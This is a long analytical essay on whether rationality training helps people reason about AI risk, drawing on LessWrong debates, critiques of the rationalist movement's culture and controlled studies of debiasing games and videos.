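Members have judged the community by how it responded to Bitcoin. A LessWrong post discussed it in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents, and one prominent member thought it might someday be worth more than $10,000. Years later, 15% of the Slate Star Codex readers who had come from LessWrong said they had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% had made over $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C because most people in it had missed a huge opportunity. Falkovich gave it an A, arguing that many of those readers had been too young, too poor or too late to act on the advice,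 and estimating that at most 1% of Americans had made as much as $1,000. But LessWrong attracts people who work with computers, and they were probably more likely than other Americans to buy cryptocurrency anyway. A fairer comparison would be with programmers who had never read the site.

In *Why Aren’t Rationalists Winning (Again)*, a member reported in 2025 that he had once expected rationality training to give him something close to a superpower. He had taken seriously a story by Yudkowsky in which five students of rationality work out quantum gravity in a month. He had been studying his own biases since 2012 and had predicted that by 2025 he would be doing well financially and socially. He was doing well financially, as he had been before he started, but not socially. Predicting no change would have been more accurate. He suspected that he had learned his techniques as deliberate reasoning,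 which is too slow for conversation.

A reader asked the member what he was comparing himself with. The reader imagined a version of himself who had never found LessWrong, and gave that person perhaps a 10% chance of having joined a cult or lost all his money in a pyramid scheme. The member agreed that he might have avoided several unlikely disasters without knowing it. Nobody can observe the life they would otherwise have led, so this kind of testimony cannot settle whether the gains are limited.

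A different defence was that the subject was too young to judge. In *Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great*, the LessWrong member badger (2009) compared what was then known about x-rationality to school mathematics at about age thirteen. People commonly say that expertise takes ten years or 10,000 hours, and Overcoming Bias had opened less than three years before. Badger said the theory would count as a success once someone could reach doctoral level in it by age 25 or 30. One commenter doubted that each generation could build on rationality at all, and thought that calling it an art might be like speaking of an art of breathing.

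Badger's defence was reasonable in 2009, but it gets weaker each year that the expected experts do not appear. Badger also concedes much of Alexander's point about the effort required, since 10,000 hours is about five years of full-time work. Yudkowsky had said in *Go forth and create the art* that his part of the art was incomplete and that he hoped others would build on it. Looking back in *The Craft And The Codex*, Alexander was still impressed by some of Yudkowsky's work, but reported a widespread feeling among rationalists that they had made the least progress on rationality itself. Meanwhile, work on AI safety had grown into a scientific field.

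### Why AI might be an exception

Alexander's argument was about worldly success, so it does not automatically apply to AI risk. He said so in the discussion that followed, telling Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was a poor test of whether rationality helps in everyday life, because his job was to understand a rational and moral mind well enough to build one. For that job, Alexander said, ideas that were only interesting philosophy to other people became practical tools.

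Ten years later Alexander gave a more general reason. People have been trying to get money, status and love for thousands of years, and evolution shaped human brains for the purpose. If thinking for a while were enough to find a better method, somebody would probably have found one long ago. One reader objected that it took psychologists until 1999 to describe a very simple and apparently effective technique, deciding in advance what to do in a particular situation. Alexander admitted that he might be wrong about that case, but he thought rationality was really useful in areas where evolution had not prepared people and where nobody had much to gain from looking for better methods. AI risk is such an area, since our ancestors never had to judge what a superintelligent machine would do.

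Some of his reasons for expecting little therefore don't apply to AI risk. Near thinking works well in business because people see the results, and a pool player develops a feel for the table by missing thousands of shots. Nobody has had such practice with a superintelligence. In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that rationality helps most with problems people don't yet know how to solve. Raemon gives catastrophic AI failures as a case where people couldn't learn by the usual trial and error. AI risk is less of an exception if, as Paul Christiano expects, researchers can learn from earlier and weaker AI systems.

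Alexander's other reasons apply to AI too. A researcher who sees which problem matters most still has to sit down and work on it, and a government that understands a danger may lack the will to act. Good research also depends on talent, money and luck. Alexander also counted scientific discovery among his practical benefits, so his doubts covered technical research, even if they did not cover judging whether AI is dangerous.

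Someone could also accept that rationality helps people see the danger and still expect little from further study. One LessWrong member thought the movement's techniques were good at getting people to take strange ideas seriously, including the idea that AI might automate all intellectual work, and that this could lead someone to a career ten times better. But the member thought there was much less to gain after three to five such revelations, and that people would then do better to practise estimating costs and benefits or to read more of the research. Michel Justen, in *Winning doesn’t need to flow through increases in rationality* (2023), also thought that gains in rationality were bounded and "probably have diminishing returns". He advised an imaginary newcomer called Alice that some reading would help her see the world more clearly, but that after that she might gain more by looking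 after her health or starting a project that excited her.

### Knowledge of AI and general skill

When CFAR turned to AI safety in 2016, a sceptic asked why AI researchers would need its help. The sceptic argued that the people most likely to affect AI safety know a lot about AI, and that nobody learns a difficult subject without using their intelligence fairly well. Knowledge of a subject, in the sceptic's view, matters far more than general thinking skill. The sceptic accepted that AI safety raises philosophical questions, but thought the obvious way to handle them was for AI researchers to work with philosophers who specialise in them, as doctors do in medical ethics.

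A supporter of CFAR replied that people can learn a subject without examining how they think. The supporter knew a lot of mathematics, but credited raw intelligence and teachers who had pushed them. They had never considered which topics deserved their curiosity or how to learn faster. Someone like that might do excellent work on an unimportant question.

Another participant told a story from Daniel Kahneman, who had once led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. Kahneman asked everyone how long a draft would take, and the guesses centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the others had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway, and finished eight years later.

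The person who told this story meant it to show that experts do not always apply what they know to their own lives. But this team's field was judgement, and Kahneman had helped discover the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Knowing about the error did not stop him from making it. Someone pointed out that he might still have been less prone to it than other people. The sceptic said that if CFAR could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, it should be making a fortune by teaching software companies. The most useful information in the room was the curriculum expert's knowledge of the subject. General skill led the team to ask for it, but they did not act on the answer.

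Alexander argued that a doctor trained in x-rationality would not be noticeably better than others, because medicine already had more good methods for weighing evidence than most doctors used. Someone replied that x-rationalists had developed those methods. Alexander conceded that he had defined x-rationalists too narrowly, but noted that a statistics course teaches the same things "with a lot less fuss". If he is right, the most useful parts of rationality become part of each field's ordinary training, and AI researchers can learn them there. But this requires a mature field, as medicine was, where doctors could find out from their patients which methods worked.

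Yudkowsky wanted experts who also understood biases, so the practical question is what an AI researcher should study next. A researcher who has read nothing about bias might gain a lot from a first week on it, but one who has read the Sequences twice would probably learn more from another month of work with AI systems.

### Raising intelligence instead of training it

Other critics thought the general public was too far from the level of reasoning that would make a difference. In a LessWrong discussion of ways to reduce existential risk, one member agreed that the world would be much safer if everyone thought critically, but said that most people hate learning. The member guessed that the more mathematical parts of rationality required an IQ of at least 100, which would exclude about half the population, and thought it would be easier to offer people a pill that made them smarter and therefore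 richer. In a later discussion, another member said that raising the general level of reasoning was good, but thought it had to rise so far before it mattered that it was easier to persuade people about AI risk directly.

A defender of rationality training conceded that greater intelligence would have larger effects overall, but thought that the effects of rationality would be "more careful and targeted". More intelligent people are also better at building dangerous technology. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a defence of amplifying human intelligence by someone who works on it, raises the same worry. Its sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the reasons why amplification might increase the risk from AI. Better reasoners may also build dangerous AI sooner, so training avoids this problem only if it makes people wiser about what to build.

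Yudkowsky himself now puts much of his hope in greater intelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares write that nobody is close to solving the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. They think people are not yet intelligent enough for believing they have a solution to be good evidence that they have one. Alchemists were in the same position when they believed they could turn lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people one or two steps more capable than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, correct for confirmation bias, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they would not.

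These are almost the same abilities that Yudkowsky set out to teach in the Sequences. But he and Soares seem to think that even the best human reasoners fall short of what the problem requires, and they propose to close the gap by changing people's biology. They do not say that training has failed, and someone could combine the two methods. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that smarter people might also design better treaties and institutions. If these people sped up the rest of science, there would be less reason to hurry toward superhuman AI.

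A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a child born today with enhanced intelligence would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years. That is too late if AI surpasses people within 15 years. An advocate of reprogenetics (selecting or editing the genes of future children) replies in *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* that nobody should be confident AI will surpass people that soon. The proposal in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* would avoid the wait by treating researchers who already work on alignment. One sceptical reader thought that most of an adult's ability depends on how the brain developed in childhood, which would leave little for later editing to change.

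Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan cannot run alongside the race to build superintelligence. Governments would first have to stop the race, and many enhanced researchers would then need years or decades to work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether the plan would succeed even then. A researcher can start rationality training this week. But if producing an expert takes 10,000 hours, training on the scale badger imagined would also need several years that people may not have.

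### Adding the cost of practice

The argument for increasing returns, based on a plan whose ten steps must all be right, left out the effort that practice takes. Suppose the planner starts with an 80% chance of judging each step correctly, and each doubling of total training effort halves the chance of misjudging a step.

| Total effort | Chance of judging each step rightly | Chance that the plan succeeds | Gain per extra unit of effort |
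|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.975 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

The second unit of effort raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points. The next two add about 13 points each, and the four after that add about 4 each. Each further percentage point of accuracy still adds more to the plan's chance of success than the one before, but it also takes more effort to gain. Salamon could therefore be right that the best reasoners gain most from a given improvement, and Alexander could also be right that they gain least from another year of study.

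For beginners, the return to effort can rise before it falls. Under the same assumption, someone who has spent half a unit of effort judges each step correctly 60% of the time. As they improve to 80%, their chance of getting a whole ten-step plan right rises at a rate of 20 points per unit of effort. The return peaks when they get about 82% of steps right, or about 96% if the plan has 50 steps. Someone who thinks that making AI safe requires a long series of correct judgements, with no chance to repair a mistake, therefore has reason to keep training long after other people should stop.

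All of this depends on how quickly practice removes errors, and the rule of halving is only an assumption. If Alexander is right that the benefits mostly come early, the planner might reach 90% and stay there, and further effort would be wasted. If badger is right, most of the gains might come after the first few thousand hours. Even a gain of 4 points per unit would matter a lot if the plan's purpose were to prevent human extinction. But the same effort spent learning about AI might remove more errors.

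## How critics describe the movement's culture and assumptions

Scott Alexander and other sceptics question how much rationality training adds. Other critics object to the people who offer it, or to what those people take for granted. A fault in the people need not be a fault in the method, but it affects the value of the training if the lessons contain it or if students tend to pick it up from their teachers. It is also evidence against the training if the training is supposed to cure it. For example, if people have studied clear thinking for almost twenty years and still believe whatever their leaders tell them, that is a reason to doubt the lessons.

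### Intelligent people with the right tools

For *Rational Magic*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Tara Isabella Burton interviewed people who had grown disillusioned with the movement. She described the movement's central belief as the hope that clever people can save the world by learning to reason better with the right "epistemic tools". Many of them call themselves postrationalists and know one another mostly through Twitter. They share the rationalists' fondness for jargon and open argument, but they also take up meditation, Tarot or religious ritual because they think rationalists neglect the parts of life that can't be measured.

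One of them, Tyler Alterman, had been a director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He told Burton that he used to screen potential friends by whether they would be good allies in work on existential risk. He also gave up creative interests he considered irrational, and compared the result to a vitamin deficiency. He changed his mind only after severe depression and a stress-related illness left him unable to work for a few years. Another former employee of the centre said that effective altruism had made people less interesting and less vibrant.

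John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist whom many postrationalists admire, thinks rationalists have reduced reason to something like computing power. He says that reason in the ancient world was tied to wisdom, ritual and practice, and that people acquire wisdom slowly, in a community with a long history.

An earlier post on a New Atlantis blog was harsher about the neglect of tradition. Its author called LessWrong's leading writers "Vulcans", after Mr Spock's species, and complained that they discussed reason as if nobody had done so before. Scholarship comes eleventh in LessWrong's list of twelve virtues of rationality. The author compared these writers to the Marquis de Condorcet, who predicted that reason would free people from the brutality of tradition. Condorcet wrote this while hiding from French revolutionaries who also claimed to be building a better future, and he died in prison a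 few months later. The author worried that people who look hard for bias in inherited ideas may not look for it in their own.

Some of this criticism is aimed at a view that Yudkowsky rejected. For him, rationality includes achieving whatever one values, so a person who becomes ill after giving up friendship and art has failed by his standard too. Alterman came to value intuition partly because he thought it helped people find the truth, which is a reason to improve rationality training rather than abandon it. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who became a Catholic, recalled that rationalists called unexplained longings "pica", after the condition in which people eat dirt or other non-food items, often because their diet lacks something. A rationalist who felt such a craving was supposed to ask what was missing.

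Burton's interviews show that some people suffered, but not how many, because she sought out those who had become disillusioned. Alterman's story is also more about an effective altruist organisation than a course in reasoning. He might have neglected his friends and health for any cause he thought would save the world.

The neglect of politics matters more for AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal points out that war, hunger and climate change do not persist simply because people lack intelligence, and that ending them would require cooperation on an enormous scale. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, similarly criticizes people who work on AI risk for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety and anger into political action.

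If that is right, training individuals is worth less than Yudkowsky and Salamon hoped. A thousand more people who understand the danger may still be unable to stop companies that are racing one another. MIRI has partly accepted the point, since it now puts policy and public persuasion first. But campaigners still need to reason well to judge which laws would work and which predictions to believe. The postrationalists offer little help with this. According to one of Burton's sources, their motto might be the writer Sarah Perry's remark that it is better to be "interesting and wrong" than right and boring, which is bad advice for deciding whether a machine is safe.

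### A founding text, an apocalypse and an elect

The reporter Cade Metz compared the movement to a religion in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025). He described Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that serves as the movement's headquarters, as a temple. Every Tuesday evening people meet there to read and discuss the Sequences, which reminded Metz of Bible study. Each December, hundreds of members celebrate the winter solstice with songs and stories. At the celebration Metz described, the master of ceremonies, Ozy Brennan, warned that if people failed to deal with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, everyone would die, including every child.

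Metz quoted Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and professor of theology, who said religion consists of text, story and ritual, and that the movement has all three. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who has watched rationalists and effective altruists at the university for a decade, said the movement would not need to be much more "cult-y" to be a cult. He complained that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems and think about "some fantastical future".

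Burton saw a solstice celebration in New York in 2018. The organisers put out battery-operated candles one at a time to represent the end of superstition. The audience was then supposed to sit in darkness and think about death and the absence of God. The only hope offered was to support scientific projects that might prolong life or abolish death.

The movement may also have an elect, a small group who understand what others do not and must act for everyone, and movements of that kind do not have a good record. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shared many of the rationalists' interests for years but did not call himself one. In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, he recalls being put off partly by a leader who wrote in parables and taught that a select few carried the burden of steering the future.

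But writers compare almost every movement to a religion. Alexander once collected examples, which included environmentalism, social justice, capitalism, Apple and the UNIX operating system. In the comparison with environmentalism, driving a large car is a sin, recycling is a weekly ritual and global warming is the apocalypse. Even if every part of that comparison is accurate, it is not evidence about whether the planet is warming, just as rationalists' solstice songs are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

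A LessWrong member known as ZMD put a version of this objection to Metz in *My interview with Cade Metz*, recorded eight days after the article appeared. Metz had called the movement's concerns about AI "near-religious" and, in an audio commentary, had described the case for them as an argument based on faith. ZMD replied that rationalists had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument, and that an uncertain argument is not a leap of faith. ZMD also cited measurements showing that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Metz answered that nobody knew how to get from existing systems to one that could destroy humanity, and that trends sometimes stop. The trend continued over the following year, and by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

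ZMD also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the existential threat from AI above 50% and did not get that idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Metz said that many of Hinton's own students disagreed with him. Both were right, but disagreement among experts is no reason to say that only one side relies on faith.

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein describes a more literal case of religion. The former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church, Way of the Future, for the worship of a god based on AI. He wanted people to accept and worship such a machine, whereas Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building one.

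Aaronson changed his mind about the movement after speaking at LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers, in 2025. He thought the people there resembled a cult only as much as the Bloomsbury Group or the early Royal Society did. They argued with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else, and younger writers had taken over much of his role. But Aaronson is sympathetic to the movement, and he was a tenured professor visiting people he had known for years. Young members who rely on a group for housing and work are the most likely to feel any extreme demands it makes. The Zizians, a splinter group whose members are suspected of several killings, are a much more serious matter than anything Metz or Aaronson saw at Lighthaven.

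In *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han, who read rationalist blogs for years without joining the community, makes the milder argument that the movement is turning into a fandom. Its bloggers repeat the same vocabulary, explain Bayes's theorem yet again, and long for Alexander's approval. Han thinks any movement hardens when its younger members no longer want to overthrow the older ones.

It is more useful to ask whether members can reject what their leaders teach and remain welcome than to ask whether the movement is a religion. The answer to the second question depends on how one defines religion, and it would not tell anyone whether to take a class in reasoning. In 2009, Alexander rejected the leaders' teaching when he told LessWrong's readers that the study they had devoted themselves to was not that great. He remained welcome and became the community's most popular writer.

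A close community can make it hard to change one's mind. Someone whose friends, landlord and employer all fear AI has a lot to lose by deciding that the danger is small. This pressure comes from the setting, and a student who took the same lessons at a university would face less of it. But the setting may also help people keep practising. Jacob Falkovich thought that weakness of will kept most people from practising at all, and a weekly meeting with friends is a good way to keep a habit going.

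### TESCREAL and the link with eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL in their account of where the movement's beliefs come from.

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to live much longer and gain new abilities |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" minds |
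| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | People will merge with technology and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to form truer beliefs and make better decisions |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

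Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform practically any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal's summary, their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Followers of Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, tried to improve "human stock" by controlling who had children. In the 1990s a second wave hoped to do so through genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres connect the two through transhumanism, which eugenicists helped create. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

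They also argue that the old prejudices survive. In the 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes an email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Nick Bostrom claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom later apologised for using a racial slur in it but, according to Torres, did not retract the claim. In his writing on existential risk, Bostrom also raised the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because the most talented people were having fewer children. According to Torres, rationalism belongs in the bundle because a technological utopia would take a lot of clever people, so the movement tries to make people cleverer.

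Ozy Brennan, who also spoke at the solstice, wrote the most detailed reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan accepts that the term can help outsiders see what opponents have in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant who heard Republicans argue with Democrats would notice how much they agree about voting and free speech.

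Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres's article also defines "TESCREAList" inconsistently, first as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and later as anyone linked to more than one. The second definition includes a LessWrong reader who gives to an effective altruist malaria charity but has no interest in space or immortality.

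Torres thinks the bundle is dangerous because longtermism could justify almost anything. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ people living in computer simulations. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion would be worth 10⁴⁹ expected lives, far more than are alive today. Someone who trusted this calculation might sacrifice millions of living people to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. Torres cites Yudkowsky as an example, because he has argued for enforcing a halt to AI with military strikes, even at some risk of nuclear war.

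Brennan replies that people who worry about AI rarely reason from tiny probabilities, because they expect the danger to be large and to arrive soon. For someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, and they can see that as a reason to act without counting hypothetical future people. Brennan therefore thinks Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about the facts of AI. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which Brennan doubts anyone could enforce without the threat of force.

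A movement's ancestry also does not show that its ideas are false. Galton introduced the idea of correlation as well as the word "eugenics", and psychologists of every political opinion now use correlations. The history is more useful for identifying where prejudice may survive, for instance in a habit of treating IQ as a measure of a person's worth. Torres says that a former effective altruist told Vox that the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

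The charge of eugenics doesn't fit rationality training well, because its teachers assume that people can improve by learning. The charge applies better to making people more intelligent by changing their biology, the alternative in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now place much of their hope. Supporters of such plans usually say they reject the discriminatory attitudes of the older eugenicists. Gebru and Torres doubt that the plans can be separated from those attitudes so easily.

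The claim that the movement helped start the race for AGI matters more for rationality training. As Metz reported, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, which helped their company get started. Google bought it less than four years later. Torres acknowledges that Google and Microsoft also want profits, and somebody else might have funded DeepMind anyway. But if a movement gathers talented people and persuades them that AI will be the most powerful technology in history, some of them will want to build it. A course that spreads the movement's ideas along with its reasoning skills could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

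Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, a 2025 book about Silicon Valley's ambitions, criticizes the same hopes for the future. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that Becker begins with Yudkowsky, who looks forward to perfect health and immortality. Someone who longs for such things has a motive to underestimate the risks of the machine that might provide them. Yudkowsky seems to have resisted this motive, since he still calls for a halt, but others who share his hopes may find it harder to resist.

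### Offensive ideas and dangerous ones

After Alexander took down Slate Star Codex, Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020) argued in The New Yorker that rationalists had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", including scientific racism and neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy. He thought their willingness to hold orderly discussions of objectionable subjects, often with monstrous people, was part of how they saw themselves.

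Burton gives the example of Curtis Yarvin, a leading figure of the New Right, who commented on rationalist blogs when he was writing as Mencius Moldbug. Han admired much of the writing but thought some members took the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land more seriously than he deserved. Metz reported complaints about the community's interest in eugenics and race science.

Few of the movement's readers share Yarvin's politics. Han reports that in a 2024 survey of readers of Alexander's blog, about 20% described themselves as libertarian, 35% as liberal and 30% as social democratic. Aaronson, who always votes for Democrats, told The New Yorker that Yarvin had treated him as "a brainwashed person" in their political discussions and never as an equal. The closest thing to right-wing politics Aaronson saw at LessOnline was a discussion of how moderate Democrats could win over the public. The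 survey does not fully answer Lewis-Kraus, because a forum can give a lot of attention to ideas that hardly any of its members hold.

In their defence, rationalists argue that people should hear bad ideas and refute them, because banning an idea gives it the glamour of forbidden knowledge. Critics find this hard to reconcile with the movement's concern about information hazards, which are ideas that could do harm if they spread. In the best-known case, Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong user imagined that a future all-powerful AI would punish people who had not done everything they could to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years.

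The two policies are logically compatible. Someone can believe that open argument is the best cure for a false opinion and also refuse to publish instructions for making a virus, since argument would not make the instructions less useful to a murderer. But the distinction is less clear in practice, because racist ideas can also harm people when they spread, and the harm may begin long before anyone has refuted them. Banning the basilisk also gave it the glamour that rationalists warn about. Elon Musk and the singer Grimes met after both had made the same joke about it.

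This charge concerns how the movement runs its forums more than what it teaches, since a person can learn to weigh evidence without meeting a neoreactionary. But it does point to a gap in the lessons. People can use Bayes's rule to work out how far to change their minds once they have evidence, but not to decide which claims are worth examining. Someone who feels obliged to answer every clever argument will spend a lot of time on bad ones.

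The choice of guests also affects who else comes. People insulted by a discussion have good reason to avoid it, and those who remain don't hear their objections. For work on AI, the political harm may be even greater, because the movement needs to persuade governments. Han writes that even admitting to reading rationalist blogs can be awkward among liberals and progressives.

### Trust in outside experts

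In a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed asked how AGI had gone from a niche thought experiment to something that policymakers and journalists treat as inevitable. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which she had co-written earlier, addresses part of that question. It describes the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Members sustain the community through web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

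Ahmed and her co-authors illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people discuss how to do the most good. Persuaded that AI is the answer, the student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads the forums' safety research in the evenings. The student notices only later that the community behind these decisions also influences how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

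Many professions, including medicine, recruit people in this way. Ahmed and her co-authors describe a community that sustains itself, which does not prove that its members distrust outsiders. Han provides more direct evidence, describing a "citation circle" in which rationalist bloggers mostly cite one another, the Sequences, Alexander and a few books popular in Silicon Valley. He also criticises a post in which Yudkowsky argues that a universal basic income might not end poverty. Yudkowsky reasons at length about an invented country called Anoxistan but hardly engages with the research on the subject.

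The community has also built its own route into AI safety work. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, told Metz that a summer programme at Lighthaven was a more important way into the field than a university. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's burdens by working outside it, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

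The rationalists had reasons for working outside academia. For years, few academics took AI risk seriously. Aaronson admits that he used to find the rationalists' interest in superhuman AI bizarre, and he now spends some of his time on AI alignment. Universities also did not lead the development of language models. As Transformer points out, a university laboratory could have afforded to build the first GPT model, but OpenAI built it in 2018. Anyone who waited for established experts to raise the alarm would have started late. This does not show that the rationalists' own forecasts were better than other people's.

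Still, agreement is less informative when it comes from a closed community. In the example of the patient, the odds of being sick were 1 to 4, and a positive test tripled them. Three independent positive tests would raise the odds to 27 to 4, or 87%. If the second and third laboratories copied the first one's result, the odds would stay at 3 to 4, or 43%. Similarly, if three researchers say AI is very dangerous, they may all have learned it from the same essays, discussed it on the same forum and taken jobs with the same funders. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one opinion if each has checked the argument, but it may be much weaker than three independent ones.

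Rationalists know this principle well, so the fault is in how they apply it. This charge is a bigger problem for their training than the ones about religion or eugenics, because the training is supposed to teach people to notice when they are counting the same evidence twice and to look for people who might prove them wrong. If long-standing members mostly read one another, they either have not learned to do this or have learned it without changing their behavior.

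The movement's praise for its own courses calls for caution because the people who teach a workshop, pay for it, attend it and report that it changed their lives often belong to the same community. Teachers from outside that community could use the same lessons, and researchers with no stake in the result could test whether the students reason better afterwards.

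## What controlled studies show about training people to reason

Advocates and critics of rationality training disagree about four factual questions: whether training works, whether it helped the people who worked on AI risk, whether rationalists judged AI better than others did, and whether training can do harm. Psychologists have run experiments on the first. The main experiments tested lessons lasting 30 to 90 minutes, not the Sequences or a CFAR workshop. CFAR has also studied its own participants.

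Testimonials from LessWrong members don't compare them with similar people who had no training. A controlled study provides that comparison by training some people and not others. If people are assigned at random and the groups are large, the two groups should be much alike in every other way, so a later difference in their reasoning probably comes from the training.

### Games and videos against bias

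Psychologists had good reason to doubt that anyone could teach good judgement as a general skill. Weather forecasters give accurate probabilities of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics. Doctors, like their patients, change their minds about a treatment when they hear its death rate instead of its survival rate. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reviewed these findings and then tested whether a single lesson could still make people less biased.

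Researchers ran two experiments in Pittsburgh with money from IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. In the first, they randomly assigned 243 people to watch a 30-minute video or spend about an hour playing a detective game about searching for a missing neighbour. Both lessons covered confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error (blaming someone's character for behaviour that their situation explains) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers). The video explained the biases and how to avoid them. The game also led players into making biased decisions, then gave them feedback on how biased they had been, and included practice questions.

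The second experiment used a new game and video with 238 people. It covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure one hears), projection (assuming that other people think and feel as one does), and judging how likely something is by how typical it seems, which misled the students who ranked statements about Linda. In both experiments, people answered test questions before the lesson, right after it, and two or three months later.

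| Lesson | Fall in bias score straight afterwards | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

These are large effects for such short lessons, and they extended somewhat beyond what the lessons covered. The game taught three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test, but eight weeks later players were still less prone to the other three as well. Players were also less biased than people who watched the first video, even though the video was better at teaching people to recognise and distinguish the biases, with an average score of 69 out of 100 immediately afterwards against 59 for the game.

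The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests several times. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which even people who watched a video unrelated to biases were less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who played a game. About a fifth of Morewedge's participants did not complete the follow-up. Since the games took twice as long as the videos, it is hard to know whether players learned more because of the personal feedback or the extra half hour.

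Korteling and colleagues searched for every experiment that had tested people at least two weeks after training them against a bias. They found only 12 papers, 11 of them about games or videos. Most reported that the benefits of games lasted, but none had followed people for longer than 12 weeks. In the one paper on other methods, Aczel and colleagues trained 154 people and four weeks later found a slight improvement on a combined score for four statistical errors, but no lasting improvement on any single bias. Korteling and colleagues also suspected that researchers might not have published their results when training failed.

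### Whether the skill transfers

People answering test questions about biases know to watch for mistakes, but real decisions seldom come with a warning. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore hid the test in ordinary coursework. They offered the first detective game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, as free training in managerial decision-making. The students also worked through a business case in one of their regular classes, under a different teacher, and nobody told them that the two were connected. Some happened to play the game before the case, while others played it afterwards or never turned up.

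In the case, which was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. Racing would pay well unless the engine failed. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed before, but it revealed no clear pattern on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races in which the engine had held up. A student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

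Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. So an hour and a half of training seems to have led about 13 students in every 100 to a better decision, but more than half of the trained students still made the wrong one. In one version of the paper's abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the journal's abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19%, which matches the raw figures. Students' grades did not predict who would race, and neither did their scores on a business school entrance exam or on a short test of whether people stop to question an obvious answer.

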